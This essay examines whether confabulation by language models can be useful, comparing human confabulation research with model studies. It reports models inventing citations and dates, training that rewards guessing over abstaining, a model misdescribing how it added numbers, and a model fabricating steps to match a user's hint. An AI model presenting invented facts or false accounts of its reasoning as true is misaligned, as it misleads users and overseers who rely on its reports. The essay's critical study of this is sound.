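# Is some confabulation by language models functional, and what does suppressing it cost?

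## What confabulation is and what it would mean for it to be functional

Confabulation is presenting a plausible claim as true without supporting evidence, without disclosing that the evidence is missing, and without intending to deceive. The claim is usually false, but it can be true. German neurologists introduced the word into medicine in the early 1900s to describe the false memories that their amnesic patients reported. Psychologists later extended it to healthy people who explain their own choices with reasons that had nothing to do with those choices. In recent years, people have also applied the word to language models. When a user asks a chatbot for a fact it lacks, the chatbot often invents one and states it in the same even tone as the rest of its answer.

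Most people who build or study language models regard confabulation as a fault and try to remove it. A smaller group thinks some of it is useful. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend invented model output as a potential resource, drawing on older arguments about what confabulation does for people. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "confabulation" and "functional" mean, and both words are used in several senses.

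### Henry's marriage

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) introduces confabulation through a man she calls Henry, who has memory impairments after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. When someone asks how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", though it has been 30 years. He explains having four children after four months of marriage by saying they are adopted, but they are his biological children.

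Henry is based on a real 61-year-old patient known as HW, whose interview appears in Moscovitch's 1995 chapter *Confabulation*. HW laughed at his own arithmetic. He gave roughly the right ages for his sons, 32 and 22, and admitted that his story sounded a little strange, but insisted that he really believed in the four months.

The two false answers have different origins. "Four months" is a primary confabulation. On Moscovitch's account, a damaged memory search returned a wrong answer, and the check that should have caught it also failed. The adoption is a secondary confabulation, which HW produced to reconcile the four months with having four grown children. Moscovitch thinks confabulation usually serves no purpose, but he treats the secondary kind as a partial exception because it explains away a contradiction. He also reports that the most common error among patients like HW is to give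 no answer.

### Ill-grounded, and usually false

A confabulation can arguably be true, although many clinical definitions require it to be false. In the introduction to a collection on confabulation, the philosopher William Hirstein (2009) describes a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who names the wrong day of the week four times running and then correctly says it is Tuesday. The way he reaches the answer has not improved, so it seems arbitrary to say that only the first four answers were confabulations. Defining confabulation as a false claim made without intent to deceive does not help either, because that also covers jokes, sarcasm, storytelling and every honest mistake.

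Bortolotti makes the same point with two imaginary shoppers who choose from four identical pairs of stockings. Roberto takes the pair on the right because of its position, as people in a well-known experiment tended to do, but says he took it because it was the brightest. Sylvia takes the same pair because it looks brightest to her, and gives the same explanation. Both are wrong about the stockings, but only Roberto confabulates, because brightness was not why he chose them. His explanation is ill-grounded, meaning that it does not rest on the evidence relevant to the claim.

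Hirstein's definition of confabulation has six conditions. A person confabulates when she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, while her thought is ill-grounded, she does not know that it is, and she should know. The psychologists Martha Turner and Max Coltheart give a less demanding definition. In the wording that Bortolotti quotes, a person confabulates when she does not know or cannot access the answer to a question but gives one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. This second definition is easier to apply to language models because it doesn't require deciding first whether they believe anything.

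Both versions are disputed. Bortolotti and Cox (2009) concluded in *'Faultless' ignorance* that the existing definitions of this type do not give sufficient conditions. Bernecker (2017) objects in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that some genuine memories lack justification while some confabulations have it, and proposes that a memory is confabulated when it lacks the right causal link to the past. The analogue for a model would be an answer that does not trace back to any text recording the fact. For obscure dates and titles, the two tests will nearly always give the same result.

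Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of ill-groundedness in a machine in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. If one of these answers had been correct, it would still have been no better grounded than the others.

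### Hallucination, lies, indifference and fiction

The usual machine-learning word is "hallucination", which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as "plausible yet nonfactual content". Because this definition requires falsehood, it excludes a guessed birthday that happens to be right. But it includes output that contradicts text in the model's context, where there was no gap to fill. Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation", partly because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences, and partly because healthy people confabulate too. Their definition is harder to accept, because it describes confabulation as a narrative impulse to generate more substantive and coherent outputs. This makes coherence part of the word's meaning before anyone has measured whether invented answers are more coherent.

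*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, a 2026 paper, uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for errors that persist whatever one changes short of retraining the model. If the model gets the same fact right under another phrasing, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion" instead. Both kinds of error can be confabulations under the evidence-based definition, so counts based on the narrower one will miss some of the behaviour discussed here.

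Confabulation differs from lying because a liar thinks the claim is false and wants the listener to accept it. Henry does neither, which is why Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying". Confabulation is harder to distinguish from indifference to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without concern for whether they are true, and Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, argues that language models produce it because predicting the next word involves no such concern. His human example is a bored gallery visitor who improvises a remark about a Monet to sound clever. Unlike Henry, the visitor knows he is bluffing. With a model, it is much less clear what would make an invented date "sincere" rather than "indifferent", but an observer can still check whether the claim had support and whether the answer included a warning.

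If a user asks for a short story about a scholar, the model can make up the title of the scholar's thesis without confabulating, because it isn't presenting the title as true. Putting the same title in a bibliography would be confabulation. Invention on request is clearly valuable, but that value should not be counted as a benefit of confabulation.

### How a model comes to fill a gap

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In Landes's example, a sentence about knocking a pencil off something has reached the word "my", and the next word might be "desk" with a probability of 50 percent, "table" with 10 percent, "notebook" with 5 percent, and so on down to words with almost no chance. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs again.

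Developers train such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a vast body of text. In that text, an answer usually follows a factual question. The blog post *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) concluded that a model that has learned this pattern will follow the question with something that looks like an answer, whether or not it has learned the fact. Thousands of passages give the same answer for the capital of France, but the model may have learned little about an obscure person's birthday beyond what birthdays look like. It then spreads its probability over many dates, each of them a fluent continuation. Cleaner text would not prevent this, since Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even on a corpus that contains none.

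Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations and reward the outputs that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This can cut fabrication, and Kalai and colleagues list several methods that have done so for conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But post-training can also entrench guessing. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Kalai and colleagues imagine Model A, which always signals uncertainty correctly, and Model B, which is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. Model B scores higher on these tests, so developers who tune their systems to them push those systems towards B's behaviour.

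### Functional, in which sense and for whom

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over what it means for a thing to have a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) surveys their distinctions, which apply well to confabulation.

On Robert Cummins's account, the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of the whole. The heart contributes to the delivery of oxygen, and a piston contributes to a car's ability to carry people. The outcome need not be good, and the same analysis applies to how a part contributes to a disease. Henry's tale of adoption is functional in this weak sense because it helps make his account of his life coherent, whether or not it makes him better off.

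Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a trait's function by its history, as the effect that explains why the trait exists, typically because natural selection favoured the trait for that effect. Holding up spectacles is a useful accident rather than a function of noses, because noses did not spread for that reason. Some philosophers extend the idea to selection within a single lifetime, through what Justin Garson calls "differential retention". Training plausibly counts as this kind of selection, since it strengthens the dispositions that earn reward and weakens others.

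When a right answer scores one and everything else scores zero, training rewards only the correct guesses. The false ones persist because the same habit of guessing produces them. *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett's 2009 article on whether evolution ever favours false beliefs as such, uses the example of car mirrors that make objects look farther away than they are. The designers wanted a wider field of view, and the distortion is an unavoidable by-product that doesn't help the driver. Falsehoods are much the same kind of by-product when training rewards guessing.

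In the ordinary sense, something is functional if it benefits somebody, so anyone who calls confabulation functional has to say who benefits. Bortolotti notes that even within biology, a trait can help a person survive and reproduce without adding to their wellbeing, and the reverse. She claims that everyday confabulation supports people's sense of themselves as competent agents, which is a benefit to the speaker. With a chatbot, the possible beneficiaries are the user, the developer, and whoever later relies on what the user wrote.

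A confabulation can be functional in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a model's guess at a citation has one chance in ten of being right. On a test with no penalty for errors, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so training may favour guessing, and guessing does raise the score. Now suppose that a false citation harms the user as much as a true one helps her. On the same scale, the guess is worth 0.1 minus 0.9, or −0.8, to her, and she would want the model to guess only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. Conversely, in Landes's gallery example, a companion takes the bluff about the Monet seriously, looks harder at the painting and sees that the remark is true. The companion benefits, although no process selected the bluff for that effect.

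### One request, five responses

A model that doesn't have an answer can abstain, offer a guess and label it as one, ask the user a question, or search. Evidence that a confabulation helped someone therefore counts in its favour only if these alternatives would not have provided the same benefit, or would have provided it with greater drawbacks.

A user might need the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation for a reference list. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for this title, without web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. Checking everything would take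 the user a few minutes, but if she pastes one of these answers into her list unchecked, she has a false reference and no reason to suspect it.

If the chatbot had abstained, she would have known immediately to look elsewhere. But she would also have missed any partial information the model had, perhaps that the thesis was on machine learning and dates from around 2000. A model that abstains too readily will also sometimes omit a title it would have got right, an error called over-abstention.

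Asking a clarifying question takes little effort, and it helps when the user has the missing information. If she had asked for "that paper by Kalai on hallucination", asking which year she meant could be enough to identify the paper. When she wants a dissertation title she has never seen, a question mostly delays the answer.

If the model has search tools, the obvious remedy is to search. A library catalogue or the author's own page would give the title and a source she can cite. But searching takes time and computation, and it can fail if the document is not online or the search turns up a different Kalai. The model would then have to choose among the other four options.

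With a labelled guess, the chatbot would write that it does not know the title, that the thesis was probably on machine learning, and that "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" is a title it invented in the usual style. This answer includes every word of the confabulated title, so the content could help just as much as a search term or a reminder. The only difference is that the chatbot no longer claims to know the title. Any benefit of the confabulation over the labelled guess must therefore come from omitting the label, which might make the answer quicker to read or make it sound confident enough that someone acts when a hedge would have stopped them.

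## What confabulation does for people

Philosophers who think confabulation can be useful to people rely on two kinds of evidence. In experiments, healthy people explain choices whose causes they seem not to know. In clinical studies, patients who have lost much of their memory tell stories to fill the gaps. Both show that people confabulate, but it is much harder to use either to show that people benefit from it.

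### Four identical pairs of stockings

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson reported a study they had run in a shop, disguised as a consumer survey. They set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the split as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent from left to right. The right-hand pair got about 21 votes, where an even split would have given it 13. When asked to explain their choice, people talked about the quality of the stockings, and no one mentioned position. When the experimenters asked outright whether position had affected them, nearly all of them said it hadn't.

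Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the processes behind their choices. For example, when people are asked why they chose a pair of stockings, they give whatever would normally be a good reason for choosing stockings.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reject this reading. Shoppers in the study tended to look at the pairs one at a time, from left to right. Suppose each shopper's rule was to prefer the current pair if it was no worse than the previous one. With identical pairs, that rule always leads to the pair on the far right. Position then matters only because it sets the order of inspection, and a shopper who cites quality is describing her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously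 influenced that choice.

If they are right, most of the shoppers were like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who gives her real reason and is wrong only about the stockings. But the rule only requires a pair to be "no worse", so a shopper who calls her pair the best is claiming more than that. The pairs tied on quality, and she didn't mention the viewing order that broke the tie. In a philosophical commentary printed alongside Newell and Shanks, the commentator asks why nobody reported the rule if they were following it, and suggests that the experiment was "a virtual invitation to confabulation". Shoppers had no good basis for preferring any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. On this view, the study reveals little about how well people explain choices they did have reasons for. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends introspection, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of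 a decision process with the process itself.

The preference for the right is not universal either. Nakajima and colleagues list several studies in which people favoured the middle of a row, and one in which they favoured the right only when short of time. Their own field studies in Japan found a bias to the right. At a campus cafeteria with three adjacent bins of chopsticks, diners took about 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima had put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant so that they picked items off a shelf with the other hand. Those using their right hand took the rightmost item 62 percent of the time, and those using their left took the leftmost item 63 percent of the time. Left-to-right comparison cannot explain both results. The hand a person uses can evidently affect a choice between identical goods.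 Most people would never think to mention it, though this experiment did not test how participants would have explained their choices.

There is better evidence than the stockings study that healthy people confabulate reasons. Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, cite an experiment in which Hall and colleagues surveyed people's moral and political opinions, reversed some of the answers, and asked the participants to explain them. Nearly 70 percent defended a reversed position, even when their original opinion had been strong. They can't have been reporting why they gave that answer, because they had given the opposite one.

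### Patients who have lost their memories

Most of the evidence that confabulation benefits people comes from studies of patients. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2018) brings together studies of people with amnesia, brain injury and dementia.

Several of these are single-patient case studies. RM, who had suffered brain damage in a car accident, really had been named football player of the year at school, but he claimed to have won the title four or five years in a row. The neuropsychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou, who described his case, thinks such embellishments help to regulate mood. RM's relatives confirmed that several of his stories were false versions of real events, and these events had typically been important to him. OP, a woman with amnesia, described her family's past as more loving and less quarrelsome than it had been.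 Martha, who had Alzheimer's disease, kept telling people how she had learned to drive and bought her own car despite her husband's doubts. The details varied, but the story preserved her picture of herself as a woman who made her own decisions.

These cases make it plausible that a distorted story can express something true about a person, but they cannot show how RM or Martha would have felt without the stories.

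The group studies have a different weakness. They mostly measured something other than confabulation. Jetten and colleagues compared people at different stages of dementia and found higher wellbeing among those with severe memory impairment than among those with mild impairment. One hypothesis is that people in the late stages can remake their past more freely because fewer facts constrain them. But their wellbeing could also be higher because they no longer noticed what they had lost. Rankin and colleagues compared patients with one of two forms of dementia to healthy people and found that the patients underestimated how submissive and unsure of themselves they had become. That may be comforting, but people can have an outdated self-image without inventing anything.

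Addis and Tippett asked people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people to describe who they were. People who had lost more autobiographical memory gave fewer and more abstract answers and had a more negative sense of self. This link was strongest for memories of childhood and early adulthood. The study is good evidence that losing memories of one's past damages one's sense of self, but it doesn't show that an invented past repairs the damage.

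Cohen-Mansfield and colleagues gave people with dementia activities that used information about their own lives. These activities raised wellbeing and engagement and reduced agitation compared with activities that did not use it. If the information was true, as it presumably was, the study supports the idea that identity matters to these patients and suggests that confabulation is not the only way to sustain it.

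The argument about social contact is that confabulating gives a patient something to say, which keeps her in conversation, and that conversation is good for her mind. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett support the claim about conversation's benefits with experiments by Ybarra and colleagues, in which even a small amount of social interaction improved memory and cognitive performance. For the claim that confabulating keeps patients in conversation, they rely mainly on observations of how people with dementia talk and withdraw. A direct test would compare patients with similar memory gaps, some of whom confabulate while others say they don't know. There should be enough patients who don't confabulate, since Moscovitch reports that giving no answer is the most common error among patients like Henry. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett say that more evidence is needed and hope that philosophers' interest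 will prompt such studies.

### Why a false explanation might help

Healthy people have no comparable gap in their memories, so Bortolotti needs a separate argument for them. In one of her examples, a company director hires Tim over Arya. Arya interviewed just as well and has just as much relevant experience, but the director has an unconscious bias. When someone asks why she chose Tim, she says that he was more confident and had done more relevant work.

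Bortolotti first claims that the director cannot give the true explanation, for any of several reasons. The director may have no access to the information, because introspection does not reveal the bias. She may have learned about implicit bias at a training workshop but refuse to apply it to herself, because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. Or she may know the relevant fact and dismiss it as too silly to be the reason, as most people would if told that they chose their stockings by position.

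When people can't know the true explanation, the alternative to confabulating is to offer none. For example, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and suffer no harm. Most people said it was wrong and then struggled to say why. Some predicted birth defects or emotional damage, although the story rules these out. Bortolotti thinks people rarely say "I don't know" in such cases because they do not realise that they don't know.

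Giving a false explanation, rather than none, lets the director see herself as a competent person who decides for reasons. It also connects this decision to her others, so she comes to see herself as someone who values confidence and experience. Bortolotti argues that people who see themselves this way try harder, persist after setbacks and reach more of their goals, including learning. She cites a study by Wells and Iyengar in which graduates looking for work did better and felt better when they played down how much their preferences had shifted.

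The explanation also gives other people something to correct. Once the director has said that Tim is more experienced, a colleague can check the claim against the two CVs. The colleague couldn't do this if she had kept her hunch to herself.

Bortolotti thinks confabulation can be better than the truth in one respect. A shopper who learns about position effects and says "it must have been because it was on the right" explains her choice more accurately than one who praises the softness of the fabric, but her explanation doesn't help her see herself as a discerning customer.

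The weakest part of this argument is the claim that feeling competent makes people do better. The research behind it is on self-enhancement, self-efficacy and the illusion of having consistent preferences, none of which is the same as giving a false reason for a choice. People also have many other reasons to think they are competent, so a shopper who admitted that she had picked some stockings at random would probably still be motivated to pursue her goals. Bortolotti accepts that the choice of stockings matters little, and expects the effect to matter more for moral views and hiring decisions, which people identify with. False explanations can also do the most harm in those cases.

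### What it costs

A person who confabulates usually forms more than one ill-grounded belief. The director has misidentified the cause of her decision, and she also believes that Arya is less confident and less experienced than Tim. Bortolotti considers these further beliefs a significant drawback, along with the loss of a fuller understanding of one's own reasons. In a hiring decision, the confabulated explanation also makes the bias harder to detect.

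Confabulation does more harm in some cases than in others. Bortolotti imagines a woman, Freya, who chooses between two different nightgowns. She takes the one on the right because of its position, but says she chose it for its softness. It really is softer, so although Freya has confabulated about her reason, she has not acquired a false belief about the nightgown.

For patients, the drawbacks include a life story that matches reality less well and may contradict itself. Each new invention to reconcile the contradictions takes them further from the facts, which can lead to bad decisions and poor predictions. Bortolotti says that the benefits do not cancel the drawbacks, and she adds on the blog Imperfect Cognitions that confabulation need not be good for people overall.

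### Epistemic innocence

To describe beliefs that are faulty but useful, Bortolotti uses the term "epistemic innocence". Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett define it for distorted memories by two conditions:

- *Epistemic benefit.* The memory gives the person a significant benefit to knowledge, which may consist in preventing a serious loss of knowledge.
- *No alternatives.* The person does not have available a less distorted memory that would give the same benefit.

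The word "innocence" comes from criminal law, where a defence can be a justification or an excuse. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence is justified because the act prevented a serious harm. Someone who acts under duress is excused because she could not have done otherwise. The benefit condition resembles a justification, and the lack of alternatives resembles an excuse.

One example from the literature is a woman with dementia who remembers walking on the beach with her parents that morning. The walk took place 60 years ago, and misdating it leads her to believe falsely that she is young and her parents are alive. But the memory also preserves her knowledge that she grew up by the sea and loved those walks, at a time when she is losing most of what she knew about herself. She cannot recall the walk with its correct date. If no other memory would preserve that knowledge, hers is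 epistemically innocent.

A belief judged innocent is still unjustified, and its harms may outweigh its benefits. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett don't settle whether they do, and expect the answer to depend on the person. They think a stronger sense of self may well be worth the inaccuracy for someone with a degenerative illness, but may not be for someone whose errors are easy to correct.

The second condition may also be too narrow, because it compares the distorted memory only with other memories. A care worker might give the woman the same benefit, with less distortion, by showing her a photograph album. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett consider a similar objection and agree that the availability of therapies would matter, but say they know of none that provides the relevant benefits in dementia. Healthy people have more options. The director, for example, could look at the CVs again,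 which makes it harder to argue that she had no alternative.

Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, extend the idea from beliefs to the mechanisms that produce them. In a standard experiment, people study a list such as "baker, butter, dough, flour, wheat" and later recall the word "bread", which was not on it. With six such lists, participants recalled the missing word 40 percent of the time, as often as they recalled words they had seen in the middle of the list. Believing that "bread" was on the list helps no one. But the error may come from a habit of associating things that go together, and the same habit lets a new employee predict what she will find in an unfamiliar office. The false belief is then a by-product of a useful mechanism. This claim is more modest than the claim that the false belief itself is useful, and the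 evidence for it is better.

### Predictable partners and lasting marriages

Murray and Finocchiaro agree that confabulation is useful, but they think its benefit is that it helps people cooperate, partly because they doubt Bortolotti's premises. She writes as though priming, disgust and implicit bias constantly sway people's choices, so that people need a story to feel in charge. Murray and Finocchiaro cite meta-analyses that found such factors have only small or narrow effects on behaviour. One covers disgust experiments like the one Bortolotti relies on, in which Schnall and colleagues found that a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgements harsher.

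Murray and Finocchiaro also cite a review by Newell and Shanks that is sceptical of unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for these influences, but argue that the review understates that evidence. The size of the influences is still in dispute, so Murray and Finocchiaro try not to rely on them.

One explanation of confabulation starts from the many choices people make between equivalent options. A shopper facing a shelf of identical boxes of pasta would waste time comparing them, so she picks one at random. But people who work together need to predict one another, which gives everyone a reason to appear consistent. When somebody asks the shopper why she took that box, admitting that she picked at random would make her seem less predictable. She instead gives a reason that makes the choice look like part of a pattern.

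The other benefit Murray and Finocchiaro propose is resilience, and their evidence comes from marriage. The likelihood of divorce is between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the group. When Fowers and colleagues asked people how likely their own marriage was to fail, the average estimate was 22.6 percent and the most common answer was zero. In other studies, people rated their partners as more attractive than outsiders did, and couples who idealised each other reported being more in love. Murray and Finocchiaro suggest that a couple who thought their chances were no better than even might give up during a bad year, while a couple who overestimated their chances would stay together. They expect the same of other long commitments, such as giving up smoking or learning an instrument.

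Murray and Finocchiaro argue that people can keep up such beliefs when the facts are in plain view because confabulation involves "willful ignorance". A person has information that would stop her from making the claim if she brought it to mind, but she fails to do so because it threatens something she cares about. Her commitments keep it out of her deliberations without her deciding to ignore it. In support, they cite a study by Solomon and Vazire in which people overrated their partner's looks but could accurately report how attractive others found the partner, so they had the accurate information.

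If that is right, it is a problem for epistemic innocence, because a wife who could give a realistic estimate under slightly different questioning has a less distorted belief available to her. Bortolotti could reply that the belief is unavailable for motivational reasons, but she and Sullivan-Bissett count that as a weaker kind of unavailability.

The marriage studies do not clearly show a benefit, since couples may idealise each other because they are already happy. People who are content with their marriage also have some reason to think their risk of divorce is below average, though an estimate of zero is still hard to defend. It is also a stretch to call all of this confabulation, since someone can have a generous opinion of their husband without using it to fill a gap in an explanation.

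A false reason helps others only if it predicts something. Suppose a woman says she chose her stockings for their softness when in fact she took the nearest pair. If her sister buys her a softer pair next year, the explanation has made the woman seem more predictable than she is. It would become useful if she started choosing soft stockings because she had said she liked them. Bortolotti mentions work by Strijbos and de Bruin on this possibility, that how people describe themselves shapes what they do later.

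Murray and Finocchiaro propose a test in which researchers ask people who recently signed up for a marathon how likely they are to stick to the training, and let some of them answer anonymously. If confabulation serves cooperation, anonymity should reduce it, especially among those who care most about finishing. The experiment might also help distinguish the two accounts, since confabulation that mainly supports a runner's own sense of competence should persist even when answers are anonymous.

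### Trust, correction and an abusive partner

If a person often gives false explanations, others may stop trusting her and stop having the conversations that were supposed to help her. Bortolotti accepts that this is a danger for patients such as Henry, whose stories are easy to recognize as false. She thinks it matters less in everyday life, where confabulations are usually plausible and may sound more convincing than the truth.

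But this reply weakens another part of her case. Plausible stories preserve trust because nobody challenges them, which also means that nobody corrects them. The director's colleagues will find the mistake only if they doubt her enough to reread the CVs. Some confabulations may be believable enough to keep a conversation going but doubtful enough to be worth checking, though Bortolotti gives no evidence of how common those are.

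Someone who said "I don't know" might also be corrected more readily, because listeners would see that the question is still open, whereas a confident explanation suggests that it is closed. Bortolotti replies that this depends on how listeners understand the answer. If they hear "there is a reason, but I can't tell what it is", she grants that they will discuss it at least as readily as after a confabulation and may be even more likely to exchange views. If they hear "I chose at random", they will probably drop the subject. In her view, neither answer supports the speaker's sense of agency as well as a confabulation would. That may be so, but her argument then rests mostly on the benefit to the speaker's self-image, because admitting ignorance can be just as effective in prompting correction.

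The philosopher Elly Vintiadis raised a harder case, which Bortolotti discusses in her blog post *Confabulation: good, bad, or inevitable?*. A woman whose partner beats her says that he didn't mean to push her, that he had been drinking, or that all couples fight. These excuses preserve her sense of control and keep her from feeling helpless. Because she thinks her situation is normal, she may also talk about it, and a friend may tell her that it isn't. So far, her story seems to have the same benefits as the director's. But in a society where men commonly beat women, her friends will agree that all couples fight, and the confabulation will keep her from recognising the abuse.

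Bortolotti answers that she meant only that a belief can be innocent, not that any particular belief is. Whether it is depends on the person's state of mind, the evidence available to her and the people she talks to. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it means that general arguments about competence and coherence cannot show that a given confabulation helps anyone. To establish that, someone has to look at what happened afterwards in that relationship or on that hiring panel, including the effects on people other than the speaker. The director's explanation protects her self-image but harms Arya, who loses the job.

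### What would take its place

Bortolotti considers teaching schoolchildren about priming, emotional reactions and implicit bias, so that the true explanations of their choices would seem less outlandish. She says this would be worth doing if it reduced confabulation, but asks what would then support people's sense of themselves as competent and coherent.

She herself suggests helping people override the influences they would disown. For instance, if the director's firm removed names and photographs from applications and agreed on its criteria in advance, "he had more relevant experience" would be more likely to be the real reason. The director could then keep seeing herself as a fair employer, with better grounds for doing so.

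This will not work for someone whose memory is failing. The SPECAL method of dementia care recommends not contradicting patients' false reports, and even encouraging patients to relive the past if it makes them confident. The Alzheimer's Society in Britain objected to this as "systematic deception". Fotopoulou's advice to the staff treating RM, which Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett quote, falls between contradicting the patient and playing along. As long as RM's stories did not interfere with his daily life, the staff were to avoid directly confirming or denying them. Instead, they were to respond with natural curiosity, keep him on the topic, and discreetly add correct background information where they could. RM would still have had someone to talk to about football, and might have learned a little more about his own career.

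## Whether the argument about people carries over to models

Bortolotti's defence of human confabulation depends on four conditions: the person cannot reach the real explanation; she has no better answer to give; her story keeps her self-image coherent, which helps her carry on; and telling it gives other people a chance to correct her. A similar defence of a model's confabulations has to identify something in the model or its surroundings that meets each condition.

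### How close the resemblance is

Some writers think people and models confabulate in essentially the same way. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) compares patients with Korsakoff's syndrome to language models and calls the parallel formal rather than metaphorical. The patient fills a gap with what usually happens, the model fills it with likely words, and neither checks the result. The process that produces the error also produces the patient's conviction and the model's fluency, so only an outsider, such as a caregiver or a fact-checker, can detect the error. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) extends the comparison to healthy people, who often treat their inferences as facts. They rarely mark the difference when they write, so a model trained on their text learns to express memory and speculation with equal fluency.

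Other writers regard the shared habit as a strength. Moscovitch thought healthy people distort their memories in everyday lapses much as his patients did, which suggests that everyone fills gaps when reconstructing their past. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) treats storytelling as a way to make sense of things, and proposes using models to imagine what might have happened to people whom the archives left out. The model would offer several stories, constrained by the surviving evidence, instead of asserting one.

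On the other side, Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not confabulate, even metaphorically. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also see a sharp difference between how people and models relate to knowledge. These sceptics may well be right if confabulation requires belief, as it does on Hirstein's definition, but Turner and Coltheart's definition does not require it.

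The dispute matters less for the question of benefit, because two systems can make errors in the same way without both benefiting. A false memory may comfort a woman with dementia because she is losing track of her own life, and predicting the next word doesn't put a model in that position. The archive proposal doesn't depend on the parallel between people and models either, because its value comes from labelling the stories as possibilities.

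### What a model cannot report

Models lack some facts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives the example of events after a model's training data ends. Rephrasing the question will not elicit such a fact, so it is at least as inaccessible as the 30 years missing from Henry's account of his marriage.

A model may also be unable to report its own workings, and the best example comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum as something near 92. Another worked out the last digit from what was in effect a memorised table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

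Children learn that method at school, but the researchers did not find it in the computation they had traced. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas training shaped its way of doing sums directly, with no written method to copy. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens model explanations in general to the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave. Claude described how people usually add, much as the shoppers cited whatever usually makes stockings good.

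The tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captures a small part of what the model does. Still, when they traced the sum again in the conversation where they asked the model for the explanation, they found the same pathways.

Whether Claude's answer was a confabulation depends partly on what the question meant. Bortolotti describes a shopper, Swati, who takes "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request for a good reason to choose it, whatever her actual motive was. If "How did you get that?" is likewise a request for a way to reach 95, Claude gave a good one, and a schoolchild would find it more useful than an account of parallel pathways. But "I added the ones" is a claim about what happened, and it would mislead anyone trying to find out how the model works. Claude could avoid this by writing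 "you can get this by adding the ones", which would be just as useful to the child.

The explanation didn't help Claude with the sum either, since Claude had already answered. Bortolotti's company director can at least use her false reason to guide her next decision. Showing a similar benefit in Claude would require evidence that describing the school method changed how it added afterwards.

Confabulation about harder calculations is more harmful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude's output sometimes described calculating the cosine of a large number when the researchers found no sign of any calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to the hint. A user who supplied her own wrong result and hoped for an independent check would then get a false confirmation, which would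 be worse for her than no answer.

### Whether a better answer was possible

Like Bortolotti's director, a model can fail to detect that it lacks the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people, but Anthropic found that this safeguard can fail when the model recognises a name and has no other information about the person.

However, many inventions do not seem to be like that. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether the answer was honest. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted there affected the reward for the main answer. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, in five tests of hallucination, the model invented something and admitted it 39.2 percent of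 the time. It invented something without admitting it 2.9 percent of the time, which means it admitted about 93 percent of its inventions.

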